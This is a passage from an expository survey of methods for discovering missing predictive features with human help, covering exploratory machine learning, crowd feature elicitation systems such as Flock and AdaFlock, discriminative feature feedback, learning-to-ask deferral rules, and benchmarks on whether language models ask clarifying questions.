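| Zernike moments | 73.8 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 86.3 |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89.4 |
| Basic shape | 57.5 | 71.1 | 79.8 | 87.0 |

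With the poorest measurements, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. With the best, the search did not improve it, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%. The 2020 version and the 2021 conference paper report the same accuracies apart from rounding, but the first reports 1,200 test images and the second 1,400. Nine digits with 200 images each would leave 1,200 for testing once the training images are removed.

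Zhang's team also removed parts of the procedure to see what each contributed. The cascade mattered most when the original features were good. With profile correlations as the original features and a 10% budget, adding the cascade raised accuracy from 71.8% for the new model alone to 92.4%. Median elimination mattered most when the original features were poor. With basic shape as the original features and a 30% budget, replacing uniform allocation with median elimination raised the cascade's accuracy from 78.3% to 87.0%.

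The learner was also better at choosing a candidate when it needed one. Starting from basic shape with the largest budget, it picked one of the two most useful candidates 90% of the time. Starting from profile correlations, it did so 44% of the time, compared with 40% for picking at random from five candidates. Wrong choices did little damage with profile correlations because the original model already answered most cases well.

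These gains are relative to a learner that collects no extra values. A 30% budget covers 900 values, and recording one candidate feature for every training image takes 600. Someone who already knew that profile correlations were the best measurements could have done this for them with a third of the budget left over. A model with only those measurements scored 93.4%, compared with 87.0% for the search that started from basic shape. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their method with an expert's guess or with using the whole budget on a randomly chosen candidate, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from searching well and how much from having any extra feature.

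The accuracies are probably somewhat too high as well. According to the 2021 paper, the team chose the final abstention threshold, from four options, by its accuracy on the test images. A health centre could not choose a threshold this way without knowing which of its patients had cancer. The team did the same for the ordinary model, so the comparison between the two models is fairer than the individual figures.

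### Nine sensors on the body

A second test used data from people who wore nine motion sensors, each on a different part of the body. Each sensor supplies 13 numbers, including acceleration and rotation. Zhang and colleagues selected 2,000 records of walking, running and jogging, and used 600 for training. They labelled the jogging records at random as walking or running, gave the learner one sensor, and offered the other eight as candidates. They ran the test ten times with each sensor as the starting one.

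With eight candidates and a 30% budget, the learner could collect 1,440 readings. Uniform allocation would give each candidate 180 training cases, whereas median elimination would give the winner 60 + 120 + 240 = 420.

Exploratory machine learning was more accurate than the ordinary model and than versions of itself with parts removed. With a 30% budget, median elimination selected one of the two most useful extra sensors for eight of the nine starting sensors. For the ninth, it chose a sensor that would have given 91.8% accuracy if recorded for all the training data, compared with 93.6% for the best available sensor. Such a mistake reduces accuracy only slightly, and it is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a good model but not the best feature.

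### Wrong labels that follow a pattern

In all three experiments, the labels of the hidden class were random, which makes a hidden class much easier to find. If half the joggers are labeled "walking" and half "running", a model with good enough features will have low confidence on joggers as a group and abstain on them. The random labels also explain how the ordinary model reached 93.4% on the digits without collecting any new features. About a third of the images belonged to the hidden class, so a model that never abstained could not have scored much above 67%.

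Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. Suppose 300 patients at a health centre have identical records, but 100 have asthma, 100 have pneumonia and 100 have lung cancer. A CT scan would separate all three groups, and θ is 0.3.

If the staff recorded half the cancer patients as having asthma and half as having pneumonia, the scan works as intended. The new model correctly diagnoses 200 patients and abstains on the 100 with cancer, whose labels are evenly split. Its loss is 0.3 × 100/300 = 0.10.

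Now suppose the staff recorded all the cancer patients as having pneumonia. The original model still abstains on everyone, because only two thirds of the patients are labeled "pneumonia", just under the 70% cut-off. The learner collects the scans and trains a new model. Every patient whose scan shows cancer is labeled "pneumonia", so the new model confidently predicts pneumonia for all of them. Its loss falls to zero, even though it misdiagnoses 100 patients. The cancer class remains hidden despite the right feature being in the data. A doctor looking at the scans might notice it, but the procedure would send no cases for inspection.

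The score can also undervalue a feature. With the random labels, imagine that a cheap blood test detects lung cancer perfectly but cannot tell asthma from pneumonia. The labels are evenly split both among patients who test positive and among those who test negative. The best model abstains on everyone with or without the test, so its loss stays at 0.30 and the test scores no better than a useless one. Features score well when they separate the known classes, and the method finds a hidden class only as the group that remains confusing afterwards. The hidden column in the artificial data both separated the known classes and identified the hidden one.

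### Trusting confident answers

The cascade accepts every confident prediction of the original model, so it never collects the new feature for those cases. Patients whom the staff consistently mislabel would therefore never get a scan, such as those with disease B at a clinic where the staff wrote "A" for everyone. The 95% check would not reveal the problem because it compares predictions with the same recorded labels.

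Zhang and colleagues argue that they need this assumption. Lakkaraju and colleagues look for confident errors by paying for the true labels of selected cases, but Zhang's team replies that hardly anyone could supply those labels from an inadequate record. That is true of staff who see only the record, but a hospital that later treats some of the patients could report their eventual diagnoses, and even a few such reports might expose a group of confident errors. The 2020 version suggests, as future work, asking people for more information about these errors.

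### Where the candidates come from

Every feature value in these experiments costs the same, even though a CT scan costs far more than a temperature reading. *The Price of Knowledge*, a paper on bandit problems in which the learner pays to see results, notes that earlier work on those problems also largely assumed uniform costs.

Zhang's team also looks for a single best feature, which can miss features that help only in combination. Suppose every patient has either disease A or disease B, and each of two tests is positive for half the patients with each disease. If the two results differ exactly when the patient has disease B, the tests together identify the disease. But both tests look useless when scored separately, so median elimination may drop them in the first round. The researchers say a version that chooses several features would have to account for such relationships.

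*GenZ* (2025) fills in a candidate column using a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data. The foundation model uses an item's description to classify whether a feature written in words, such as "historical war film", applies to it. The statistical model treats the true value as uncertain because the foundation model may misclassify the item or the feature may be badly worded. Trying many candidates could then take little work, since nobody would have to inspect thousands of films. But the method works only when the information is already in the item's description or in what the foundation model learned in training. For example, it could turn a doctor's written notes into new columns, but it could not supply the result of a scan that nobody has performed.

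The procedure also works only if someone has put a useful candidate on the list. If nobody at the health centre suggested a CT scan, the learner would spend its budget on the other candidates and return the best of those. In the experiments, the digit measurements and sensor readings came from existing datasets and the researchers withheld them from the learner, so nobody had to look at the failing model and suggest what to record. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as bringing a human into the learning process, and they list a better account of human ability as future work.

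## How can people be asked to name features nobody has listed?

Exploratory machine learning can choose among the clinic's eight tests, but someone has to think of the tests first. A designer can ask doctors, crowd workers or anyone else who can look at the cases. Most systems that do this ask people what to record and have a program make the prediction, because people are often better at noticing relevant facts than at combining them.

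### Noticing and combining

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded a set of features for each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. But a regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, did predict survival from the features the same doctors had recorded. The features therefore contained useful information that the doctors lost when they combined them into an overall rating.

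Dawes's own example concerns 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, whom professors rated from 1 to 5 some years after admission. He predicted the ratings from each student's entrance test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. A regression on these three numbers gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19, although Dawes could check this for only 23 of the students. Putting the three numbers on a common scale and adding them without weights gave 0.48. In small samples, fitted weights pick up chance patterns, and Dawes suggests they need 15 or 20 cases per feature before they beat equal weights. To use the unweighted sum, a person only has to choose the three numbers and know that higher is better for each.

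Researchers also fitted a linear formula to each judge's predictions and used the formula in the judge's place. When 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to tell neurosis from psychosis, 26 of them were less accurate than their own formulas. Each formula used the psychologist's own weights but applied them the same way every time. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their formulas did, but that result reversed when another researcher rescaled the financial data.

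Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing information and coding it (filling in the values of a feature) but bad at putting it together. The evidence that they code well is stronger than the evidence that they choose well. The three numbers in the Oregon study were standard parts of an application, and no one had to propose something new to record. The emergency doctors described earlier fit the wider pattern, since their decisions were less accurate than a simple score but contained information the score lacked.

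### Why tagging repeats the obvious

The simplest way to collect features is to show people one case at a time and ask for descriptive words, or tags. Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, tried this with ten video clips from an online dictionary of American Sign Language. Ten crowd workers produced 33 tags, mostly about the signer's hair, clothes or hand movements. A person who sees a single clip cannot know which of its properties vary from clip to clip. The same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt performed all ten signs, so every tag fitted every clip and none could be used to tell the clips apart.

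Zou's team instead showed each worker three cases and asked for a feature that two of them share and the third lacks. Workers still give the same answers repeatedly when the sets of three are random. Suppose half the faces in a collection are men's and half are women's, and workers notice this first. Three random faces include both sexes three quarters of the time, and workers can answer all of those questions with "male" or "female". For random sets of sign-language clips, 60% of the answers were about whether the sign used one hand or two.

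The researchers' adaptive method avoids such repeats:

1. The program picks three cases at random, leaving out any set that a known feature already splits two against one.
2. A worker names a feature that two of the three share.
3. Other workers mark which cases in the whole collection have that feature.
4. The program repeats these steps until the known features split every set of three.

Once it has "male" and "female", the program shows workers only three men or three women, so they have to name something else.

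Zou and colleagues calculate the saving for M unrelated features, each present in a share p of the cases. A particular feature splits a random set of three two against one with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p)

which is 3/8 when p is one half. The adaptive method needs at most M/q questions on average. If all workers notice features in the same order, random sets need at least 1/(1 − q)^(M − 1) questions, because workers mention the least noticeable feature only when no other feature fits. For 20 features with p at one half, the adaptive method needs at most 53 questions on average and random sets need more than 7,500. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of cases. It also leaves out the work of marking each feature across the collection, which any method would have to pay for.

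The gap was smaller with real workers, who don't all notice the same things first. Zou's team ran four methods on three collections of 100 items and stopped each after 35 questions. They counted a feature only if at least 10% of the items had it, at least 10% lacked it, and it differed from every other counted feature on at least 10% of the items.

| Method | Sign-language clips | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
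|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of three, adaptive | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Sets of three, random | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Pairs, adaptive | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Tagging | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Pairs did badly because a few good features soon told every pair apart, and the program ran out of questions.

These counts measure variety, and a varied list may still be useless for a particular prediction. Workers comparing patients at the clinic could name 25 distinct features, from eye colour to shoe size, none of which distinguishes disease A from disease B. The method never uses the labels, so it cannot steer workers towards features that predict them.

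### Comparing cases from opposite classes

*Flock* (Cheng and Bernstein, 2015) describes a system that asks workers to compare examples that differ in the outcome being predicted. The system starts with a question such as "Is this a good Wikipedia article?" and a set of labelled examples. It shows a worker one random example from each class without the labels. The worker guesses which is which, then explains in a sentence how the two differ. In early trials the researchers showed the labels and asked only for the explanation, but workers thought harder about the differences when they had to guess.

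A hundred comparisons with three workers each produce about 300 explanations, many of them near-duplicates. Flock groups the explanations by wording, and other workers rewrite each group as a yes-or-no question. For example, "looks away from the camera" and "her eyes were too shifty" belong to groups that became questions about eye movements. Three workers then answer each question for every example, and the majority answer becomes the feature value. A standard learning program sets the weight of each feature. Naming the features cost about $35 per task, and collecting the values for each feature cost about $12.

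Cheng and Bernstein tested Flock on six tasks, using ten randomly picked features from the crowd for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 50.

| Task | Workers guess the answer | Ready-made features | Crowd's features | Crowd's and machine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings by Monet or Sisley | 64 | 69 | 74 | 77 |
| Honest or fake hotel reviews | 65 | 87 | 72 | 92 |
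| Good or mediocre Wikipedia articles | 78 | 72 | 78 | 84 |
| Popular or unpopular jokes | 58 | 56 | 63 | 65 |
| Answer that a questioner chose as best | 60 | 57 | 65 | 71 |
| True or false claims in videos | 53 | – | 61 | – |

A program using the crowd's features beat the crowd's own guesses in five tasks and tied in the sixth, with an average gain of about six points. Workers could see the same material either way, so the gain comes from having a program combine the features, as Dawes would have predicted. Most tasks had only 200 examples, which gives each figure a standard error of about three points. The consistent direction across tasks is therefore better evidence than any single task's result.

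Workers were also bad at judging their own suggestions. For each task, ten workers ranked the ten features by importance, and Cheng and Bernstein compared the rankings with how strongly each feature correlated with the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.16. On average, workers ranked repetition as the least important feature of a joke, but it was the most predictive. The number of people who suggested a feature didn't reliably indicate how predictive it was either. A designer who kept only the most popular suggestions, or those workers ranked highest, could easily discard the most useful feature.

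For hotel reviews, the crowd's features were much less accurate than the ready-made ones, which were counts of word pairs, but adding the crowd's features to these counts still raised accuracy from 87% to 92%. For the paintings, the ready-made features were compressed colour values, which were crude even by 2015 standards. A current image model would be much harder to beat, so the table is better evidence for comparing people's guesses with their features than for comparing people with machines.

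The useful features in these tasks were also visible in the examples workers saw. Workers correctly suggested that flowers, and lilies in particular, point to Monet. They could see the flowers in the paintings, although the table had no column for them. A worker comparing two patients with identical clinic records would find no difference between them. A doctor would have to meet the patients, or know from elsewhere that a scan exists. Reading jokes has the same limit, since a joke may become popular only because someone posted it before the others, and nobody can discover that from its text.

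### Showing people the model's mistakes

When workers compare random pairs, they mostly notice differences that the model may already use. Flock can therefore collect features in stages. It builds a decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, and finds the branches where many cases are misclassified. It then asks workers to compare only cases from one of those branches. On Wikipedia articles, a tree that checked for missing citations and short sections did poorly on articles with neither fault. When workers saw only those articles, they suggested features about the content, such as the level of detail. Accuracy rose by 12 points on the branches extended this way.

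*AdaFlock*, by Takahama, Baba and colleagues (2017), makes this focus on errors systematic. It borrows from boosting, a technique that trains a series of simple models, each concentrating on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. After every round, each training case gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(y × H(x)))

Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and H(x) is the combined score of the models so far, whose sign is their prediction. A case with a score of 2 has a weight of 0.12 if the prediction is right and 0.88 if it is wrong. The program shows workers cases with probability proportional to weight, so the misclassified case is about seven times as likely to appear as the correctly classified one. Workers describe what separates the two classes in this sample. Other workers then fill in the new features for every case, and the program trains another model on them.

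The team ran ten rounds with ten features each and compared the result with 100 features collected in a single batch, as in Flock. They trained on 200 cases and tested on another 200.

| Task | Workers guess the answer | 100 features in one batch | 100 features over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings by Monet or Sisley | 56.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% |
| Genuine or posed smiles | 72.0% | 71.5% | 78.0% |

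AdaFlock matched the single batch's accuracy after two or three rounds, or 20 to 30 features. Some later features were valuable. In the fifth round, workers proposed asking whether a painting shows the ground, which helps identify Sisley, and test accuracy rose by 10 points. In the seventh, they noticed that posed smiles are often short, and accuracy rose by 8 points.

The smiles don't fit Flock's pattern, because a batch of 100 features did no better than asking workers for the answer. Each comparison also used 200 test cases, so an advantage of 6.5 points is encouraging but imprecise. People who study a model's errors may invent features that explain only the noise in those examples, but here the gains persisted on new cases.

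AdaFlock identifies errors by assuming that the labels are correct. At a health centre where staff recorded lung cancer as pneumonia, people would be asked to explain how the mislabelled cancer patients resemble the pneumonia patients. AdaFlock also shows people only mistakes that occur in its training data, so they would never see the white dog from the earlier example.

### A feature for each mistake

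A person can also supply features one at a time, while the model is in use. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that classifies animals. In one round, the program predicts "mammal" for a seahorse and outputs as its reason that the seahorse is similar to an earlier case, a horse. A person replies that the seahorse is a fish and names a feature that separates it from the horse, "lives in water".

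That feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too. This narrower comparison, which the program has already chosen, makes the question easier than asking what distinguishes fish in general.

The program stores what it learns as a list of rules, each tied to an earlier animal, plus a default answer for animals that match no rule. When the default is wrong, it writes a new rule. When a rule is wrong, it adds an exception to that rule. Dasgupta and colleagues ran the program on a standard dataset of 101 animals, with a frog as the default. Three of its mistakes went as follows:

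| New animal | Program's answer | Correct class | Separating feature | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Amphibian, like the frog | Other | No backbone | New rule: no backbone means "other" |
| Girl | Amphibian, like the frog | Mammal | Gives milk | New rule: gives milk means "mammal" |
| Termite | Other, like the worm | Insect | Six legs | The worm's rule now excludes animals with six legs |

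The researchers assume that the cases fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that for any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every case in one and of no case in the other. They prove that the program will then make at most m² mistakes, however long it runs.

Every mistake adds one condition to the list, either as a new rule or as an exception to an old one. Each of the m groups can supply at most one rule, so there are at most m rules. A rule starts with one condition and gains another only when it wrongly covers a case from a different group. The new exception excludes that entire group, so a rule can gain at most m − 1 exceptions, for a total of m conditions. The list therefore has at most m² conditions, so there can be at most m² mistakes.

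With ten groups, the program would make at most 100 mistakes, whether there were 20 possible features or infinitely many. Ordinary learning from labels gets harder as the number of features grows, because the program has to work out which ones matter, but here the person tells it. The limit is fairly tight, because with an unlucky order of cases and features, the program can make at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes for m groups, or 36 for ten.

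The program made 14 mistakes on the animals before its rules fitted all the data. A computer took the person's place in that run, picking separating features at random from the 21 already recorded, so the experiment demonstrates the algorithm but doesn't test whether people can name suitable features.

A newly named feature takes less work to adopt under this scheme than under exploratory machine learning. Because the program assumes that the feature holds for the whole group, it needs values only for new cases, not past ones. If a doctor named the scan as the difference between two patients, the clinic could start using it with the next patient, as long as that patient was scanned.

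However, the clinic's scan would break the assumption behind the proof, because its result doesn't match the disease in one patient out of ten. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) studied what happens when some answers don't fit the assumed pattern.

They began by assuming perfect answers in a more general setting, where the designer can specify any set of possible teachers. For each set, they defined d as the smallest number of mistakes that any method can guarantee not to exceed. One of their examples shows how much naming a feature can help. Every record has an endless list of yes-or-no columns, and the correct label is always the value of one particular column. A program that learns from labels alone can be wrong on every record, because infinitely many columns always fit the records it has already seen. If a person also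 names the separating feature, the first mistake identifies the column, so d is 1.

Now suppose that up to k answers are wrong, in the label, the feature or both. Bar Oz and colleagues give a method that makes at most

(k + 1)d + k

mistakes. It starts again from scratch whenever it has made more mistakes than would be possible with a perfect teacher. For d = 10, five wrong answers raise the limit from 10 mistakes to 65. The team also proves that for some tasks no method can do much better. In ordinary learning from labels, by contrast, each wrong label adds roughly one mistake, plus a term that grows more slowly. Named features can therefore teach a program much faster than labels, but in the worst case the program also depends far more on their being right. For the particular model that Dasgupta's team used, a later algorithm makes the damage less severe.

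Every method so far also needs the person to put the difference into words. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) describes an online game for people who can see a difference but may struggle to name it. Players tell apart similar birds, such as the northern flicker and the red-bellied woodpecker, and can reveal the details of small circular areas of the picture. The areas they choose show the program where to look. This suits some of the knowledge that experts can't explain, but only when it concerns something in the picture.

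### Choosing from a list that already exists

People might also help by picking the important features out of a table that has too many, such as the survey of American families, which has thousands. In *Humans in the Loop*, Filippova, Gilroy and colleagues (2019) asked experts and members of the public how important different survey variables were for different outcomes. They used the answers to remove variables before training a model, and also gave the model people's ratings as scores to take into account.

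Neither way of using the answers clearly helped. Models restricted to the variables people favoured made worse predictions, and adding the scores alone made predictions slightly worse than leaving them out. The team did not rule out that other ways might work.

This contradicts Flock less than it first appears to, because rating the importance of a listed variable is a kind of weighing, and Flock's workers were also bad at weighing. They helped by mentioning properties that had no column, which Filippova's participants could not do because they chose from variables the survey already had. The interviews with the same families came closer to what Flock's workers did. They turned up Lola's helpful neighbour, although nobody has tested whether recording such help improves prediction.

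The result weakens the case for having experts shorten a list of candidates. If a clinic's doctors named 40 possible tests and then voted for the best eight, they might discard the useful one. If the budget allowed, it would be safer to collect a few results from each of the 40 tests before choosing.

### Language models as a source of features

A designer with no expert available can ask a language model, which can list dozens of candidate features in seconds. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) introduced an early system for this, CAAFE. The designer describes a dataset and its columns in words. The language model writes code that computes a new column from the existing ones, and the system keeps the column if it improves predictions on cases held back from training. CAAFE improved results on 11 of 14 datasets. The average probability that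 the predictions ranked a random positive case above a random negative one rose from 0.798 to 0.822. Language models have improved so much since then that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

But a better language model would not remove this design's main limit. If two cases match on every recorded feature, they also match in any column that a program computes from those features. The clinic's 200 patients would still have identical records, and the best achievable error would stay at 40%. A computed column can help a model find a pattern already in the data, such as a ratio of two measurements that a simple model would miss.

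A language model that took the doctor's place would have to propose something to record, such as the scan. It may be able to suggest tests that a particular doctor has never used, but it would not have the doctor's observations of the patients unless someone wrote them down. A model asked about school grades could easily suggest "help from neighbours" as a feature, but only people who knew Lola could report that she had it.

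Language models can more easily replace the workers who fill in the values. Cheng and Bernstein tried a primitive version of this with 1,000 Wikipedia articles. They trained programs on word pairs to predict how workers would answer questions such as whether an article has a strong introduction. Combining these predicted answers with ready-made features gave 79% accuracy, compared with 84% for Flock with real workers' answers in the original test. For some questions, such as whether an article cites reputable references, the programs did no better than chance. A current language model can read the article itself, as the GenZ system does with descriptions of films.

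It is hard to compare people and language models fairly as sources of new features. Researchers have published analyses of many public datasets, so a language model may name a good feature because its training data included a report that the feature worked. A fair comparison would use a problem whose data and results appeared only after the model's training ended. Researchers would give the model, some experts and some crowd workers the same description and examples, record every proposed feature for new cases, and measure how far each list reduced the error. Recording the features takes the most work, but a panel asked to judge the lists instead could easily favour the wrong one, since Flock's workers ranked repetition last among the features of a popular joke.

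## When should a model ask a person about the case in front of it?

Even after the clinic's model has learned what a scan implies, someone has to scan each new patient. Scanning everybody would take a lot of time, so the model needs a rule for when to ask. If it could ask about several things, it also needs a way to choose among them.

### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

When a model defers to a person, any information that only the model had goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A patient has one of four equally common conditions, and two yes-or-no facts determine which. The model has one fact from the patient's vital signs, and a doctor has the other from asking the patient about their medical history.

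| Abnormal vital signs (model) | Relevant history (doctor) | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 |

If the vital signs are normal, the model has to guess between 0 and 2. If there is no relevant history, the doctor has to guess between 0 and 1. Each is right half the time, and so is any system that picks one of them to decide. If the doctor instead tells the model about the history, the model can identify the condition every time.

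The one-half figure assumes that the model and the doctor both guess at random. A doctor who always assumed normal vital signs would be right about every patient who had them. The model could defer on exactly those patients and guess on the rest. The system would then be right 75% of the time, which is the best deferral can do here.

Learning to Ask, the method Pugnana's team proposes, trains two models. The standard model uses only the record, and the enriched model also uses the person's reply, which might be a test result, a set of probabilities or a written report. A selection rule uses the record to determine which model answers. Deferral is the special case in which the reply is a verdict and the enriched model repeats it.

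The designer sets a budget β, the largest share of cases on which the system may ask. For a case with record x, the rule is

gain(x) = expected loss of the standard model − expected loss of the enriched model

ask if gain(x) > τ

where τ is the lowest threshold, zero or above, that keeps the share of cases with questions within β. The researchers prove that this rule is the best one for any given pair of models.

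This differs from asking whenever the model has low confidence. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and can afford to scan 200 of them.

| Patients | Number | Error without a scan | Error with a scan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan separates the diseases | 200 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Scan barely helps | 300 | 45% | 42% | 3 points |
| Record is nearly enough | 500 | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

With no scans, the clinic would expect 240 errors. Under the rule, it uses all 200 scans on the first group, which reduces the expected errors to 180. Scanning 200 of the least certain patients, who are in the second group, would reduce them only to 234.

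In practice, the system has to use past cases that have both a reply and a correct answer to estimate the gain. So someone must have answered the same question many times before the system can learn when to ask it.

### Results on chest X-rays

Pugnana's team tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had checked each image for four conditions, including fractures and collapsed lungs, and the task was to decide whether a patient had none of them. The researchers used these stored annotations to simulate an expert, so no doctor answered questions during the experiment. If two of three physicians had reported a fracture, for example, the simulated expert reported one with probability two thirds. Its verdict was "healthy" if it reported none of the four conditions.

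When the reply was just this verdict, Learning to Ask was about as accurate as deferral, and both barely beat the expert alone. In another version, the reply was the share of physicians who had reported each condition. Learning to Ask was then up to about five percentage points more accurate than deferral, with the largest gain when it could consult the expert on 90% of the images. It was more accurate than either the expert or the model working alone only when it could ask about at least 95% of the images, so it would save a hospital's doctors little time.

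Some of the improvement from the richer reply may come from consulting more doctors, because the verdict imitates one physician while the shares combine at least three. The physicians had also looked at the same images as the model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an expert knows something the data lack. The team's artificial task is closer to that situation, because the simulated expert used two features and the standard model used two others. When it asked about every case, the enriched model was about 20 points more accurate than the expert.

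Training the enriched model first made the selection rule rely on it too heavily, and the standard model learned poorly. Adding a small penalty for each question during training largely fixed this. On the X-rays, the penalty raised accuracy by up to about 16 points when the standard model had to answer 90% of the cases.

### Different questions for different people

Learning to Ask decides when to ask, but the question is always the same. Lage, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) study a problem they call human feature integration in *Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions*. They consider predictions about people who know relevant things about their own lives. The useful question varies from person to person. For example, a model predicting how a patient's depression will develop might need information about one patient's sleep and another's lack of transport. An earlier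 version of the paper appeared as *Leveraging Human Features at Test-Time*.

The person doesn't need expertise in what the model predicts. In one of the team's invented examples, a transgender man arrives at an emergency department with a record that lists him as female. His haemoglobin is high for a woman, so a model flags him as at risk of heart trouble. He takes testosterone, which can raise haemoglobin, but neither he nor the doctor realises that this matters. He couldn't correct the prediction even if someone explained it to him, but he could easily say whether he takes testosterone if asked.

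To choose a question, the program estimates how uncertain the prediction would still be after the answer. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two outcomes is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of relapse and can ask about sleep or transport.

- **Sleep:** the patient is equally likely to answer yes or no, and the answer would move the estimate to 90% or 10%. Either way, 0.47 bits remain.
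- **Transport:** a yes would make relapse certain, but only 5% of patients with this record would say yes. A no would leave the estimate at about 47%. On average, 0.95 bits remain.

The program asks about sleep, updates its estimate and repeats the calculation for the remaining questions until it reaches its limit of perhaps ten questions. If a patient's record already made the answer about sleep obvious, it might start by asking about transport.

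Lage's team tried this on two existing datasets. In one, the model had to identify a recipe's cuisine from its ingredients. It always had data on the 33 ingredients with one-word names and could ask about 87 others. In the other, it had to identify a bird from 48 attributes and could ask about 123 more, all related to colour. The team measured performance by F1, as in the Dutch births competition. Ten questions closed at least half the gap between having none and all of the extra features. On the recipes, choosing ten questions for each recipe scored 0.30, and asking the same ten about every recipe scored 0.26. On the birds, choosing questions individually helped only after the first six.

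Nobody answered questions in these experiments, because the "human" features came from existing columns. The model had also trained on the values of all those features. The results therefore support the method for choosing questions, but they don't show that people have useful knowledge about themselves or will report it accurately.

In *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, Li, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) looked at some of these assumptions. They told online workers that an AI would predict their salary from their age, education, experience and sector, and asked what else it should consider. They excluded 66 of the 107 responses, mainly because 49 people said they had used generative AI to answer. Many of the remaining suggestions resembled columns in existing salary datasets, but others, such as industry certifications, did not. Of the 41 people left, 25 preferred a version of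 the AI that used their suggestions and three did not want it. Being asked for suggestions did not significantly change how accurate they expected the AI to be.

In a second study, 58 people chose five of 22 health questions for a model that would predict how they rated their own health. They mostly picked questions about alcohol, diet and exercise. The program usually started with the same question for everyone and then chose from about eight others, which covered more topics. People were confident in their own choices, yet most said they would rather use the program's. The predictions varied too much for the researchers to tell which choices were better. The researchers had also picked a dataset on which the program already worked well, which favoured it in the comparison.

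These studies suggest that people can offer plausible facts about themselves and don't mind being asked. They don't show whether the facts improve predictions, which the researchers plan to test next. Flock's workers also suggested plausible features but misjudged which ones mattered. The model also couldn't use a newly suggested feature, such as an industry certification, until it had values for that feature from other people.

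### Noticing that a request is incomplete

In both methods described so far, a designer lists the possible questions and trains the model on past replies. A language model asked to "recommend a laptop" has no such list. It has to notice that the budget is missing, choose a question that will reveal it, and use the reply in its recommendation. A model can do one of these steps well and another badly.

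Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured how often language models notice when a request is missing information. They started with more than 100,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that contained everything needed for a good answer. They then wrote two vague versions of each, one without a clear goal and one that also lacked most of the details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". Their test, VagueBench, uses the original and both vague versions of 250 of these requests.

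Seven language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in response to at most 11% of the vague requests. Newer models have since replaced these three. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The table shows how often (in per cent) one of the seven, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question first.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal removed | Goal and most details removed | Complete request |
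|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Instructed to ask questions | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained to ask questions | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

The instruction made the model ask more often but hardly helped it notice missing information, since it asked about complete requests more often than about requests without a goal. Training taught it to tell the two apart. This ability carried over only partly to AmbigQA, a dataset that contains questions with several valid answers. The trained model asked about 16% of those, up from 1%. It may have learned to recognise the particular kind of vagueness the researchers created.

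The number of these requests that needed a question is also debatable. Two graduate students judged that at least 96 out of 100 vague requests did, but they could see the complete versions, which makes the missing details look more important. Someone who sees only the short request might reasonably give a general answer and let the user correct it.

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can run into gaps in their information long after the initial request. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps. For example, an agent might have to count "quick" pit stops in a database without a definition of "quick". The agent can send questions to a language model acting as a colleague, which supplies the missing information if a question matches a gap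 and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Four models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given all the information at the start, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. A large fall was likely because the team had kept only tasks that models could rarely pass without the missing information. An agent also had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, the highest share of the four models. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all the gaps in a four-gap task only 14% of the time.

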